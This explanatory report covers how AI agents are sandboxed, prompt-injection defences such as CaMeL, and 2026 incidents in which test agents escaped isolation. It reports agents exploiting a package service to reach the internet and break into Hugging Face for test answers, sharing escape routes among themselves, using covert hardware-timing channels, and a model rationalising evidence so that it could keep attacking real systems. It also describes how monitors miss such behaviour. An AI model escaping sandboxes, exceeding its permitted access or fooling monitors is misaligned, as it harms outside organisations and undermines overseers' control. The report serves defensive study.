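Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can reach the internet only through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of permitted domains. The list starts empty. The proxy's main limitation is that it checks where data is going but not what the data is. As Anthropic puts it, "the agent can send data to any allowed domain".

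This matters most for large sites. Anthropic gives the code-sharing site GitHub as an example of a permitted site through which data could leak. Anthropic also warns that a program may be able to reach sites not on the list, because by default the proxy does not decrypt traffic and relies on the destination name the program supplies. A customer can install a stricter proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but then has to maintain it.

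OpenAI's Codex searches a stored index of the web by default instead of fetching live pages, which gives an attacker less chance to show the agent a page written to target it. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. When OpenAI uses Codex internally, it lets the agent contact expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

A one-way link like those on reactor safety systems would rarely help sandbox an AI agent, because an agent that reads the web has to send requests, and a request can carry data out.

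### Credentials the agent can use but not see

A proxy can also keep passwords and keys away from the agent by adding them to requests after the agent sends them. Anthropic recommends this for deployments that need extra security. Claude Code can give commands a meaningless placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key. OpenSSH protected its signing key in much the same way.

When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, a setup phase installs the software the project needs, with access to the network and the customer's secrets. OpenAI's system removes the secrets before the agent starts work.

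Hiding a key from an agent protects it from theft but not from misuse. If the key allows its holder to delete a database, an agent that can send requests with it can do so without seeing the key. The customer therefore has to create keys with narrow powers. If a user does not specify where Claude Code's proxy may use a key, the proxy will substitute it in requests to every permitted site.

### Human approval and its replacement

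An agent often has to ask its user before crossing one of these boundaries. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier figure from Anthropic was roughly 93%. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

A test with known dangerous commands is more informative. According to the software blog Hyrax, people in Anthropic's study stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while a *classifier*, a second model that judges each command, stopped 937 (89%). People stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since fewer interruptions make its product more useful, and testers may take less care than people protecting their own computers,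 but the gap is still large. Anthropic made the classifier the default reviewer for most subscribers, but not for enterprise customers.

The classifier can still let dangerous commands through. Suppose an attacker gets an agent to try five, and the classifier has an 89% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. It would stop all five about 56% of the time (0.89⁵). A human reviewer with a 13.6% chance of stopping each command would stop all five less than once in 20,000 such attacks. Real attempts would not be independent, because an attacker who finds a wording that the classifier accepts can reuse it.

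According to Hyrax, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them and 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections presumably had nothing to do with safety, but the difference suggests that people read a plan more carefully than a command that follows many others.

### Why every wall can hold and the agent still do harm

Suppose Email-Bot runs in a flawless virtual machine, can contact only the mail server and cannot read the password. A stranger sends it a message with hidden instructions to forward the owner's private mail. Email-Bot is allowed to read the message and send mail, so it can follow the instructions without breaching the sandbox. The intruders at Ukraine's electricity companies similarly used valid logins to get past the gateways.

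Privilege separation worked for OpenSSH because its designers could list in advance the few requests that the exposed process needed to make. Such a list is much harder to write for an assistant that is supposed to handle whatever its owner asks. The same part of the assistant also reads strangers' messages and decides what to do next.

The programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, compares it to SQL injection, an older flaw in which a database runs a visitor's data as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model receives the owner's request and the stranger's message as one sequence of text. Willison wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that nobody knew a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one kind of text while safely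 processing another.

Models have become better at ignoring injected instructions. *APPA* (2026) reports that leading models with no added defences now resist every attack template in AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection. But resisting these known templates does not guarantee that a model will resist new text written by an attacker.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Meta's Rule of Two accepts that an agent may be misled and limits what can follow. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

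- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Email-Bot has all three properties. Its developer could remove one by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, denying it access to the private inbox, or requiring a person to approve drafts to untrusted recipients. Meta says an agent that needs all three should be supervised, through human approval or some other reliable check.

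The rule is easy to apply, but it depends on how the developer defines "sensitive". An agent that reads strangers' text and can change a public website may do damage without any private data, yet the rule lets it act without approval unless the developer counts the website as a sensitive system. Useful agents will also often need all three properties, so they will again depend on a human approver, whose attention fades after 50 requests. Meta itself says that users may confirm a warning blindly.

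In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they describe six designs that each give up some flexibility.

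| Design | How it works | What malicious text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the details of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
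| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools | Change the results that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a short program for ordinary software to run | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before later steps | Influence the steps before the deletion |

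*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes the closest equivalent of OpenSSH's two processes. Its weakness is that untrusted text can still alter the reading model's results. For example, if the model has to find an email address in a stranger's document, the stranger can make it return a different address.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds a way to track where each value came from. Suppose a user writes, "Email the report to the person named in these notes." The planning model sees this sentence but not the notes, and writes a program in a restricted form of the Python language. In simplified form, it might look like this:

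```
notes   = read("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("Find the recipient's address", notes)
report  = read("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The plan is fixed from here on. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs it line by line and labels every value. *SPA* (2026) explains that these labels, which CaMeL calls *capabilities*, record where the data came from and who may receive it. The labels in this example are invented.

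| Value | Where it came from | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| notes | A shared file that outsiders can edit | People at the meeting |
| address | The same file, through the reading model | People at the meeting |
| report | The company's drive | Company staff |

On the second line, the interpreter passes the notes to the reading model, which has no tools and must return text in the form of an email address. The address inherits the notes' label because anyone who can edit the notes can influence the address. The planning model receives only the name of the variable that holds the address.

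Before the last line runs, a policy written in advance checks the labels. It might allow the email if the address belongs to a known contact who is permitted to receive the report. Otherwise, it might refuse or ask the user.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes. If the notes now contain an order to send the payroll file as well, the file isn't sent, because the plan has no step that reads or sends it. If the attacker has put in an outsider's address, the Dual LLM design would send the report there, but CaMeL's policy would block it. If the attacker has swapped one colleague's address for another's, and both are allowed to read the report, this policy lets the report go to the wrong person.

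The same check can also block a legitimate request. If the notes correctly name a client who is not yet a contact, the interpreter receives an unknown address from an untrusted file, just as it would in an attack. The user then has to approve the email, or the task fails.

### Benchmark results and completed tasks

Two groups that built rival systems have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, chat, banking and travel programs. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). In the same tests, SecureClaw completed 59 (61%), and few attacks on it succeeded.

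Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the 16 banking tasks three times each. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%), about half as many as with the policies off. Some runs did not finish, but CaMeL blocked every attack in those that did. Both groups had reason to show CaMeL at a disadvantage, and the SecureClaw group had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test. But the two groups independently found a similar drop in completed tasks, and the example above explains why the policies would cause one.

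In CaMeL's banking tests, Garby and colleagues count 144 pairings of a task with an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool or file that the legitimate plan would never use, so fixing the plan in advance is generally enough to stop it without the policies. On the other 47, with the policies off and one particular model, 3 of 141 attacks succeeded. In that test, turning the policies on stopped a handful of attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by about half.

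That comparison probably undervalues the policies. AgentDojo published its attacks before CaMeL existed, and someone targeting CaMeL would focus on values the plan already uses, such as an account number. A score of zero successful attacks is also less impressive now that some undefended models reach it. The better argument for CaMeL is that its plan cannot gain a new step after the agent reads the attacker's text.

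### What CaMeL's guarantee does not cover

CaMeL does not guarantee that what an agent writes is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Malicious text in the calendar cannot add a recipient, but it can change the schedule the boss reads. Regulators had a similar worry about the navigation data on Bombardier's jets.

Some tasks also require the agent to follow instructions in a document. If the user says "pay the bill as this file instructs" and an attacker has replaced the file, an agent that follows the new instructions is still doing what the user asked. Garby and colleagues consider this a limit of the whole approach, and CaMeL is not designed to stop this kind of attack. CaMeL also trusts the user's own request, so it offers little protection to someone who pastes in malicious text from a website.

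Somebody has to write CaMeL's security policies and keep them up to date. Willison praised CaMeL as the first credible defence he had seen that did not rely on more AI, but he was "deeply nervous" about anything that makes ordinary users think about security policies. If CaMeL asks users for approval too often, they may approve everything.

CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is complete, and Garby and colleagues found cases in which secret information could escape it. They proved that their own system's tracking is complete and checked the proof by computer. Their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policies on, partly because their agent's programs can explicitly mark untrusted data as acceptable. The only 2 successful attacks in 1,296 runs both used this exception, in a task that told the agent to pay whatever a file requested.

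### Extensions of CaMeL in 2026

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before it starts, whereas CaMeL checks each action just before it happens. In the paper's example, a security team forbids disconnecting a computer without approval. CaMeL might run through a long investigation and detect only at the last step that the plan never asks for approval. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of every order in which its steps could run, searches for any order that breaks the rule, and gives any it finds to the planning model to repair. It can also enforce rules about what must eventually happen, such as closing every incident ticket. It simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it may reject some safe plans.

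Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the planner has to prepare for screens it will never see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a plan with a branch for each situation it can foresee. These plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for the AgentDojo benchmark. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of everyday computer tasks.

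Attackers could not add steps to these plans, but they could influence which branch the agent took, for example with a fake button on a web page. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies because a policy can be applied to an action like "send this email to that address", but a click at a point on the screen doesn't specify what it will do. They instead compared several views of the same page, and showed that attackers could fool those checks too.

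In teams of agents, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that protecting each agent separately with CaMeL substantially reduced the number of tasks completed, and that extending the protection across the team generally caused a smaller further drop. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated teams with different layouts and found that dividing the work among more agents kept restrictive labels from spreading as far, so the system blocked fewer harmless actions. But the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. If every agent can contact every other, a team of 5 has 10 pairs to monitor and a team of 10 has 45.

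## AI test environments believed to be offline, 2026

Developers also use sandboxes to test how well AI agents can attack computers. They usually turn off many of the released product's safeguards to find out what the model can do without them, so they rely on the test environment to keep the agent away from real systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had reached the internet from environments that were supposed to be offline and had broken into other organisations' computers. In these cases, the agent is the untrusted system, and the systems that need protection are all the computers outside the test.

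### A test that was online by mistake

Irregular is a company that tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers. It was giving OpenAI's models capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice computer and find hidden text. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the environment online. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that website.

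OpenAI (2026) wrote that this "did not involve a sophisticated sandbox escape or a zero-day" (a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about). The claim was that the environment had no internet connection, which anyone could have disproved by opening an outside web page from inside it.

Irregular told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July. OpenAI did not say when the test took place, so it is unclear how long the mistake went unnoticed. Irregular paused the tests, added safeguards to the environment and began an audit.

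The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately gave agents internet access in a test that month so that they could download tools. Some agents used outside services in ways the institute had not approved. The test started on 25 July, the institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute acknowledged that it had not told the agents how they could use the internet. But it knew they were online, so it had a reason to monitor their traffic.

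### Anthropic's search of old tests

Anthropic had also used Irregular's environment. It began reviewing its old tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate and more serious incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by 24 July the company had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that, unlike in the OpenAI incident, the models had not needed an unknown flaw to get online.

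Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding between them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic listed checks that could have prevented the incidents or revealed them sooner: testing every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the tests as they ran, and reading the records more thoroughly afterwards.

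The three incidents came from six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A tester who looked at a few hundred runs would probably have seen nothing wrong, which helps explain why nobody noticed. The isolation may have failed in more than six runs, because an agent with an open connection may never use it.

The review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic found it while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using software to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access and Claude to read those. It found no further cases of similar severity.

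Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had begun a company-wide security effort in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but in this effort it had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside companies. FirstEnergy had similarly overlooked the consultant's line at Davis-Besse.

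### When the agent is told it is offline

At Davis-Besse, the false belief about the network affected only what people did. In Irregular's tests, the agents' instructions also included the claim that the test environment was isolated. Anthropic first concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise, which seemed reasonable because their instructions said they had no internet access.

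Anthropic later withdrew part of this explanation, acknowledging that it had relied too much on the models' own statements when judging what they believed. Its researchers reran one incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

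The false statement was probably only part of the cause. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give agents an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling them that no access exists. An instruction still applies even if someone has misconfigured the network.

Outside testers must also verify the sandbox before every test. They should have the model look for ways out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look elsewhere for one. Anthropic's own tests now also include a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

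Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards for sabotage and recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated too. A monitor that relies on the agent's account of its situation can fail for the same reason as the agent, so it is not an independent second layer of protection.

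### OpenAI's package service

The incident that prompted Anthropic's search began in OpenAI's own test environment, which was harder to check than Irregular's. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes and turned off internet access for some tasks. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them get these from an internal service, which had its own internet connection for downloading packages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

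The agents' machines therefore had a guarded connection to the outside through the package service. Agents exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet, and in July some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to a test.

OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, and blames previously unknown flaws in the package service. This is a fair defence up to a point, since no test can be expected to find every unknown flaw. But even without knowing of a flaw, a reviewer could have asked what an agent would be able to reach if it took over the service. A diagram of the connections would have shown that it could reach the internet. OpenAI did not say whether its validation had considered a takeover of the service.

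| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages without permission, and some forbidden internet access |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the package service fail |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, but agents regain internet access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI system |
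| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its tests to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

About eight weeks passed between the first warning signs and the discovery. The people leading the response on 5 July did not understand what the other team had seen in May. They blocked a route they knew about, removed exposed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the service. They then restarted the tests with the service still connected to the internet. The Petro Rabigh plant had also restarted after a first shutdown that nobody recognised as an attack.

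Hugging Face had meanwhile reported the intrusion to law enforcement as the work of an unknown outsider. Bailey writes in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (2026) that many experts assumed a foreign government was responsible. Bailey also complains that OpenAI had not said when it found out or whether other companies were affected. OpenAI answered both questions in its August account, which gave the dates above and said that agents had also got into a customer's application on another cloud platform.

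According to Bailey, none of the laws on advanced AI in California, Illinois or New York would have required OpenAI to report the incident. Nuclear operators, by contrast, had to report the shutdown at Hatch. Other AI test environments may therefore have failed without the public hearing about it.

OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs with software that read the models' reasoning, but it had not used this monitoring on the tests in question. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate already knowing what had happened, and a monitor may do worse on an incident nobody has studied.

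### One failure should not be enough

After the incident, OpenAI adopted the rule that compromising one task or supporting service must not by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. An agent that took over the package service would then still face another barrier. As in the lift example, a reviewer would assume that the agent controlled each part in turn and then follow the arrows.

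The rule requires a design to survive one failure, but not necessarily two. In July the agents combined several flaws, so a second barrier would have made their task harder but not impossible. The two barriers also need to be different enough that one flaw does not defeat both.

The next failure came on 20 September, before OpenAI had fully put the rule into practice. An agent in training gained limited internet access through a misconfigured name server, a machine that looks up web addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took about two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

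OpenAI had cut the time to discovery from weeks to minutes, and most of the remaining delay came after a person had started investigating. It has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control would save little time if people took two hours to decide whether to give that order, but the work now also stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

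### Training on a stored copy of the web

In October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had moved the training of its most advanced models offline, and that the models now use a stored copy of the web. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections. "Offline" here therefore means only that the models have no live web access.

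OpenAI also had its strongest models try to break out of their sandboxes, using hundreds of billions of tokens, the units of text that models process. Some escaped. Others manipulated hardware timing to communicate between machines that were supposed to be isolated, a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. OpenAI contributed fixes to the Linux kernel and other widely used free software, and built systems to detect hidden communication.

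This check is much more demanding than the validation before July appears to have been, and it found faults. However, the testers were OpenAI's current models, and OpenAI acknowledges that more capable ones may find weaknesses that these missed. OpenAI also says its monitoring catches every current attempt to get out. Outsiders cannot verify this, and OpenAI might not have counted attempts that its monitors missed.

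OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, made offline training and continuous boundary testing part of the company's general policy. The isolation applies only while a model is in research. Before public release, OpenAI's staff use the model in their own work, where it can reach the internet and the company's source code and internal messages. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this step a major change in risk and, at that stage, relies more on the model's training and on monitoring.

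OpenAI also wants developers to have to write structured safety documentation before they continue training an advanced model with rewards. It concedes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that such documents will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities and complications emerge as models improve.

### How often newer models cross the line

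Anthropic has also built tests that recreate parts of these incidents. In some, the only solution lies outside the permitted area, and in others a model cannot finish without probing or breaking the sandbox's boundary. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 was the most likely to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders.

In a copy of the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

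Anthropic designed the exercise so that a model could succeed only by going outside the permitted area. These rates therefore measure how often a model does that under this condition, not how often a real sandbox would fail.

The newer models clearly did better, but Anthropic says uncertainty about the test's design makes it hard to know how worrying the remaining 30% is.

Anthropic is also cautious about how far the results apply outside a simulation. In the copied exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, but Mythos 5 had also said that the real internet was simulated.

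## How far the older cases bear on claims about AI agents

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the same kind of isolation claims that makers of aircraft, cars and pumps published before them. The table compares twelve cases, two of which involve AI agents. The third column gives the strength of each claim: there was no connection, a connection was harmless, or a gateway guarded the connection.

| Case | What people claimed or relied on | Strength | What connected the two sides | Who found out | Disputed? |
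|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissair MD-11, 1998 | No failure of the entertainment system could endanger the flight | Harmless | A main power supply that the cabin switch did not cut | Accident investigators | No, but its part in the fire is unknown |
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | A firewall protected the plant | Guarded | A consultant's line that bypassed the firewall | Staff, after a worm got in | No |
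| Natanz, found in 2010 | No network reached the plant from outside | No connection | A person who carried code in | Outside security researchers | Largely not |
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | A chip limited what the radio could send | Guarded | The same chip, with its software replaced | Independent researchers | Not the route, but the maker denied a defect |
| Hospira pumps, 2015 | The network module was separate from the main board | No connection | A serial cable | Billy Rios | Partly; Hospira confirmed remote control of one model |
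| Bombardier jets, 2016 | No known public claim | Unknown | A link from the cabin entertainment system | Regulators announced it | No |
| Petro Rabigh, 2017 | Firewalls and a buffer zone protected the plant | Guarded | An engineer's computer, and keys left in the wrong position | Investigators, after a shutdown | Not the route |
| Boeing 787, 2019 | Flaws in one network could not affect critical systems | Guarded | Networks joined by design | Ruben Santamarta | Yes |
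| B. Braun pump, 2021 | Nobody could send the pump commands directly | Guarded | A dock whose commands the pump did not check | McAfee | Only how many pumps it affected |
| Polish heating plant, 2025 | A firewall protected the plant | Guarded | A controller on a mobile network shared with other sites | CERT Polska | No |
| Irregular's AI tests, 2026 | The tests were offline | No connection | A configuration mistake | Irregular and Anthropic | No |
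| OpenAI's AI tests, 2026 | Agents could reach only a package service | Guarded | The service's own internet connection | Hugging Face saw the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it | No |

### How the barriers failed

In six of the twelve cases, the path existed because someone had to install software or maintain equipment. The consultant at Davis-Besse supplied software. The Jeep's chip and Hospira's pumps accepted updates, and the engineer's computer at Petro Rabigh programmed the safety controllers. In Poland, the attackers started from a connection that technicians used to manage a router. OpenAI's agents needed software packages.

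An isolated system still needs new software, and the channel that delivers it can usually change the system more than ordinary traffic can. This pattern probably applies to AI agents better than any other in the older cases, because an agent that writes programs needs new packages all the time.

Some links were missing from the list people relied on. Nobody at Davis-Besse could have found the consultant's line by studying the firewall, and reading the agents' instructions would not have revealed the open connection in Irregular's tests. Finding an unlisted link takes a different kind of check, such as following every cable or trying to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox.

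In the Jeep, the link between the untrusted and safety-critical systems was known, but the untrusted side could rewrite the component that guarded it. Claude Code once had a milder version of this weakness, when settings in a downloaded project could override a user's choice about the sandbox.

Shared services are harder to notice because each user sees only its own connection. OpenAI's package service and the Polish mobile network both did what their users wanted, and the danger came from what else was connected to them.

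Other claims were true of the system as designed but not as used. For example, a safety controller at Petro Rabigh would have rejected the intruders' changes if someone had turned its key.

Organisations rarely discovered these failures by looking for them. Anthropic found its cases by searching old records, but only after OpenAI had disclosed an incident. OpenAI was slow to suspect its own agents. Fortune (2026) reported that on 17 July 2026, the day after Hugging Face announced an intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found that its agents were responsible.

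### Why twelve failures do not give a failure rate

People publish an isolation claim's failure far more often than its success, so the table is good evidence of how isolation fails but almost no evidence of how often. The same twelve failures could have come from 24 systems, half of which failed, or from 12,000 systems, of which one in a thousand failed.

To estimate how often claimed isolation fails, someone would have to list the systems before knowing which had failed, test all of them or a random sample, and publish every result. None of the public evidence fully meets these conditions. McGurk's figures on industrial networks come from companies that asked for help. The WannaCry figures cover every hospital trust in England, but only for a single worm that exploited a flaw for which a patch already existed.

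Anthropic's review also covered a known number of test runs, but its figure of about one run in 23,500 measures how often intrusions occurred, not how often isolation was faulty.

Even an accurate failure rate can mislead if it is reported only per run. At a rate of one intrusion in 23,500 runs, a developer that carried out another 100,000 runs would have about a 99% chance of at least one intrusion, if the runs were independent. They are not, because one misconfigured exercise can affect many runs, so a developer would do better to report failures per environment as well.

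There are also cases in which separation held. The cases covered here include nine candidates. In five of them, something put the barrier under pressure:

- The reactor protection systems at Davis-Besse kept working while a worm flooded the plant's network.
- The protection systems at Hatch worked when an office computer upset the control system.
- The intruders at Petro Rabigh had no way to reprogram a safety controller whose key was in the "run" position.
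- OpenSSH's split into two processes confined the effects of known flaws.
- CaMeL, the system that fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads outside text, blocked the attacks in its benchmark tests.

The other four cases are weaker evidence. The control networks of Colonial Pipeline and the Polish grid operators apparently were not compromised, but the intruders may never have tried to enter them. The only evidence for Baxter's pump is the company's own statement. Boeing says its engineers attacked a 787 and failed, but it did not publish the tests in a form that would let others repeat them.

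The nine successes and twelve failures don't imply a failure rate of 57%, because the cases are not a random sample. Even if the five tested barriers were a random sample, their five successes would be weak evidence, since a type of barrier that fails 45% of the time would still pass five independent tests about one time in 20. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300 successes and no failures.

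In every case where the barrier held under pressure, the protected side needed very little from the untrusted side, so the designers could permit little traffic or none. With so few cases, this might be a coincidence, but it fits the theory, since Rushby's method also works best when there are few communication channels to cut.

### Test it, prove it or plan to lose it

People who accept all this evidence still draw different lessons from it. One view is that nobody should rely on an isolation claim until someone has tested the system as it actually runs. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, applies this view to AI in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that how a company supervises and restricts a model often matters as much to safety as the model itself. Its examples include whether a company's monitors cover everywhere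 it uses a model.

Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in saying so, because it now carries out the deeper kind of assessment it recommends. But the older cases support its argument. Swissair's installers routed the entertainment wiring differently on different aircraft, so even a perfect review of the drawings would not have shown how each aircraft was actually wired.

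A test covers only the routes somebody tried, on the day they tried them. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July 2026. Saltzer and Schroeder's point about negative requirements also applies, because even many failed attacks do not establish that the next one will fail.

Others would rather make the claim small enough to prove, or let hardware enforce it. Rushby took this approach in 1981, and nuclear regulators took a similar one when they let data flow only outwards from safety systems. Among researchers on AI agents, Garby, Gordon and Sands come closest, with a computer-checked proof that their system tracks where an agent's data came from. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also want designs that make certain harms impossible, and accept less flexible agents in return.

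None of the twelve failures involved data travelling the wrong way through a physical one-way link. That is encouraging, although such links are rare and few people have published attempts to defeat them. The main objection is that a proof covers a description of the machine, which may leave something out. When OpenAI set its models to attack its sandboxes, some models communicated through the timing of shared hardware, which a proof about software would not normally cover. A claim may also be true but too narrow to be very useful. For example, proving that an agent cannot read a password does not stop it from misusing the account.

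OpenAI takes a third view, that isolation is one protection among several and developers should plan for it to fail. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the others as monitoring, which detects bad behaviour, and alignment, which makes a model less likely to attempt it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), published after those studies, reports that developers can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

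This is sensible up to a point, but companies have also used "layers" as an excuse. When researchers found flaws in Hospira's pumps, for example, the company pointed to the hospitals' layers of security. A second layer helps only if someone has checked it and it does not fail for the same reason as the first. Some of Anthropic's monitors would not have met the second condition, because they relied on the agent's mistaken view of its surroundings.

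A developer can combine the three views by proving what is small enough to prove, testing the rest and still preparing for a breach. The main disagreement is about where to spend limited time and money, and the answer depends on how much an agent needs to do. A model that only reads documents and answers yes or no can have a narrow, provable boundary. This is probably not possible for an agent that writes software with live web access, so its developer has to rely more on tests and monitoring.

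### What is different about an agent

In most of the older cases, the untrusted system did not search for a way out. The consultant's line at Davis-Besse carried a worm that copied itself blindly, and the Jeep's radio was a tool for two people who spent about a year preparing their attack. An AI agent can do the searching itself. Hospital staff saw little reason for anyone to break into a pump, which was a reasonable view of human attackers, but an agent trying to finish a task may try a route that no human would think worth the effort.

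Agents can also pass on what they learn to other agents. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes agents that found ways to reach the internet and shared them on an improvised message board. As a result, test runs that staff might have treated as separate attempts had become parts of one search.

AI agents also act quickly. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, counts more than 17,000 individual actions in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted a weekend. If that means 48 hours, the agents took about 350 actions an hour. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI published in August, an alert should go out within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. Agents working at the pace of the July attack could take about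 350 more actions in that hour.

Another difference is that an agent's abilities change while its sandbox stays the same. Passengers do not become much better at breaking into aircraft systems each year, but a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain the next one. OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that its Astra models might have a critical level of hacking ability and tightened its monitoring requirements for them.

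An agent's need for connections makes it harder to isolate. An agent with no tools, files or network access may be of little use to its owner.

However, developers can make an identical copy of a sandbox, attack it thousands of times and throw it away, which nobody can do with an airliner. A tester who needs 300 trials can run them overnight, although they will learn much less from repeating one attack 300 times than from trying 300 different ones. OpenAI can also have its models attack the boundaries continuously, whereas Boeing cannot stage an attack on every flight.

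Records are also easier to keep for AI agents. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of records, whereas the attacks on the Jeep left almost no evidence. Repairs are also faster. The Jeep recall took many months to reach most owners, but OpenAI rebuilt its package service within days.

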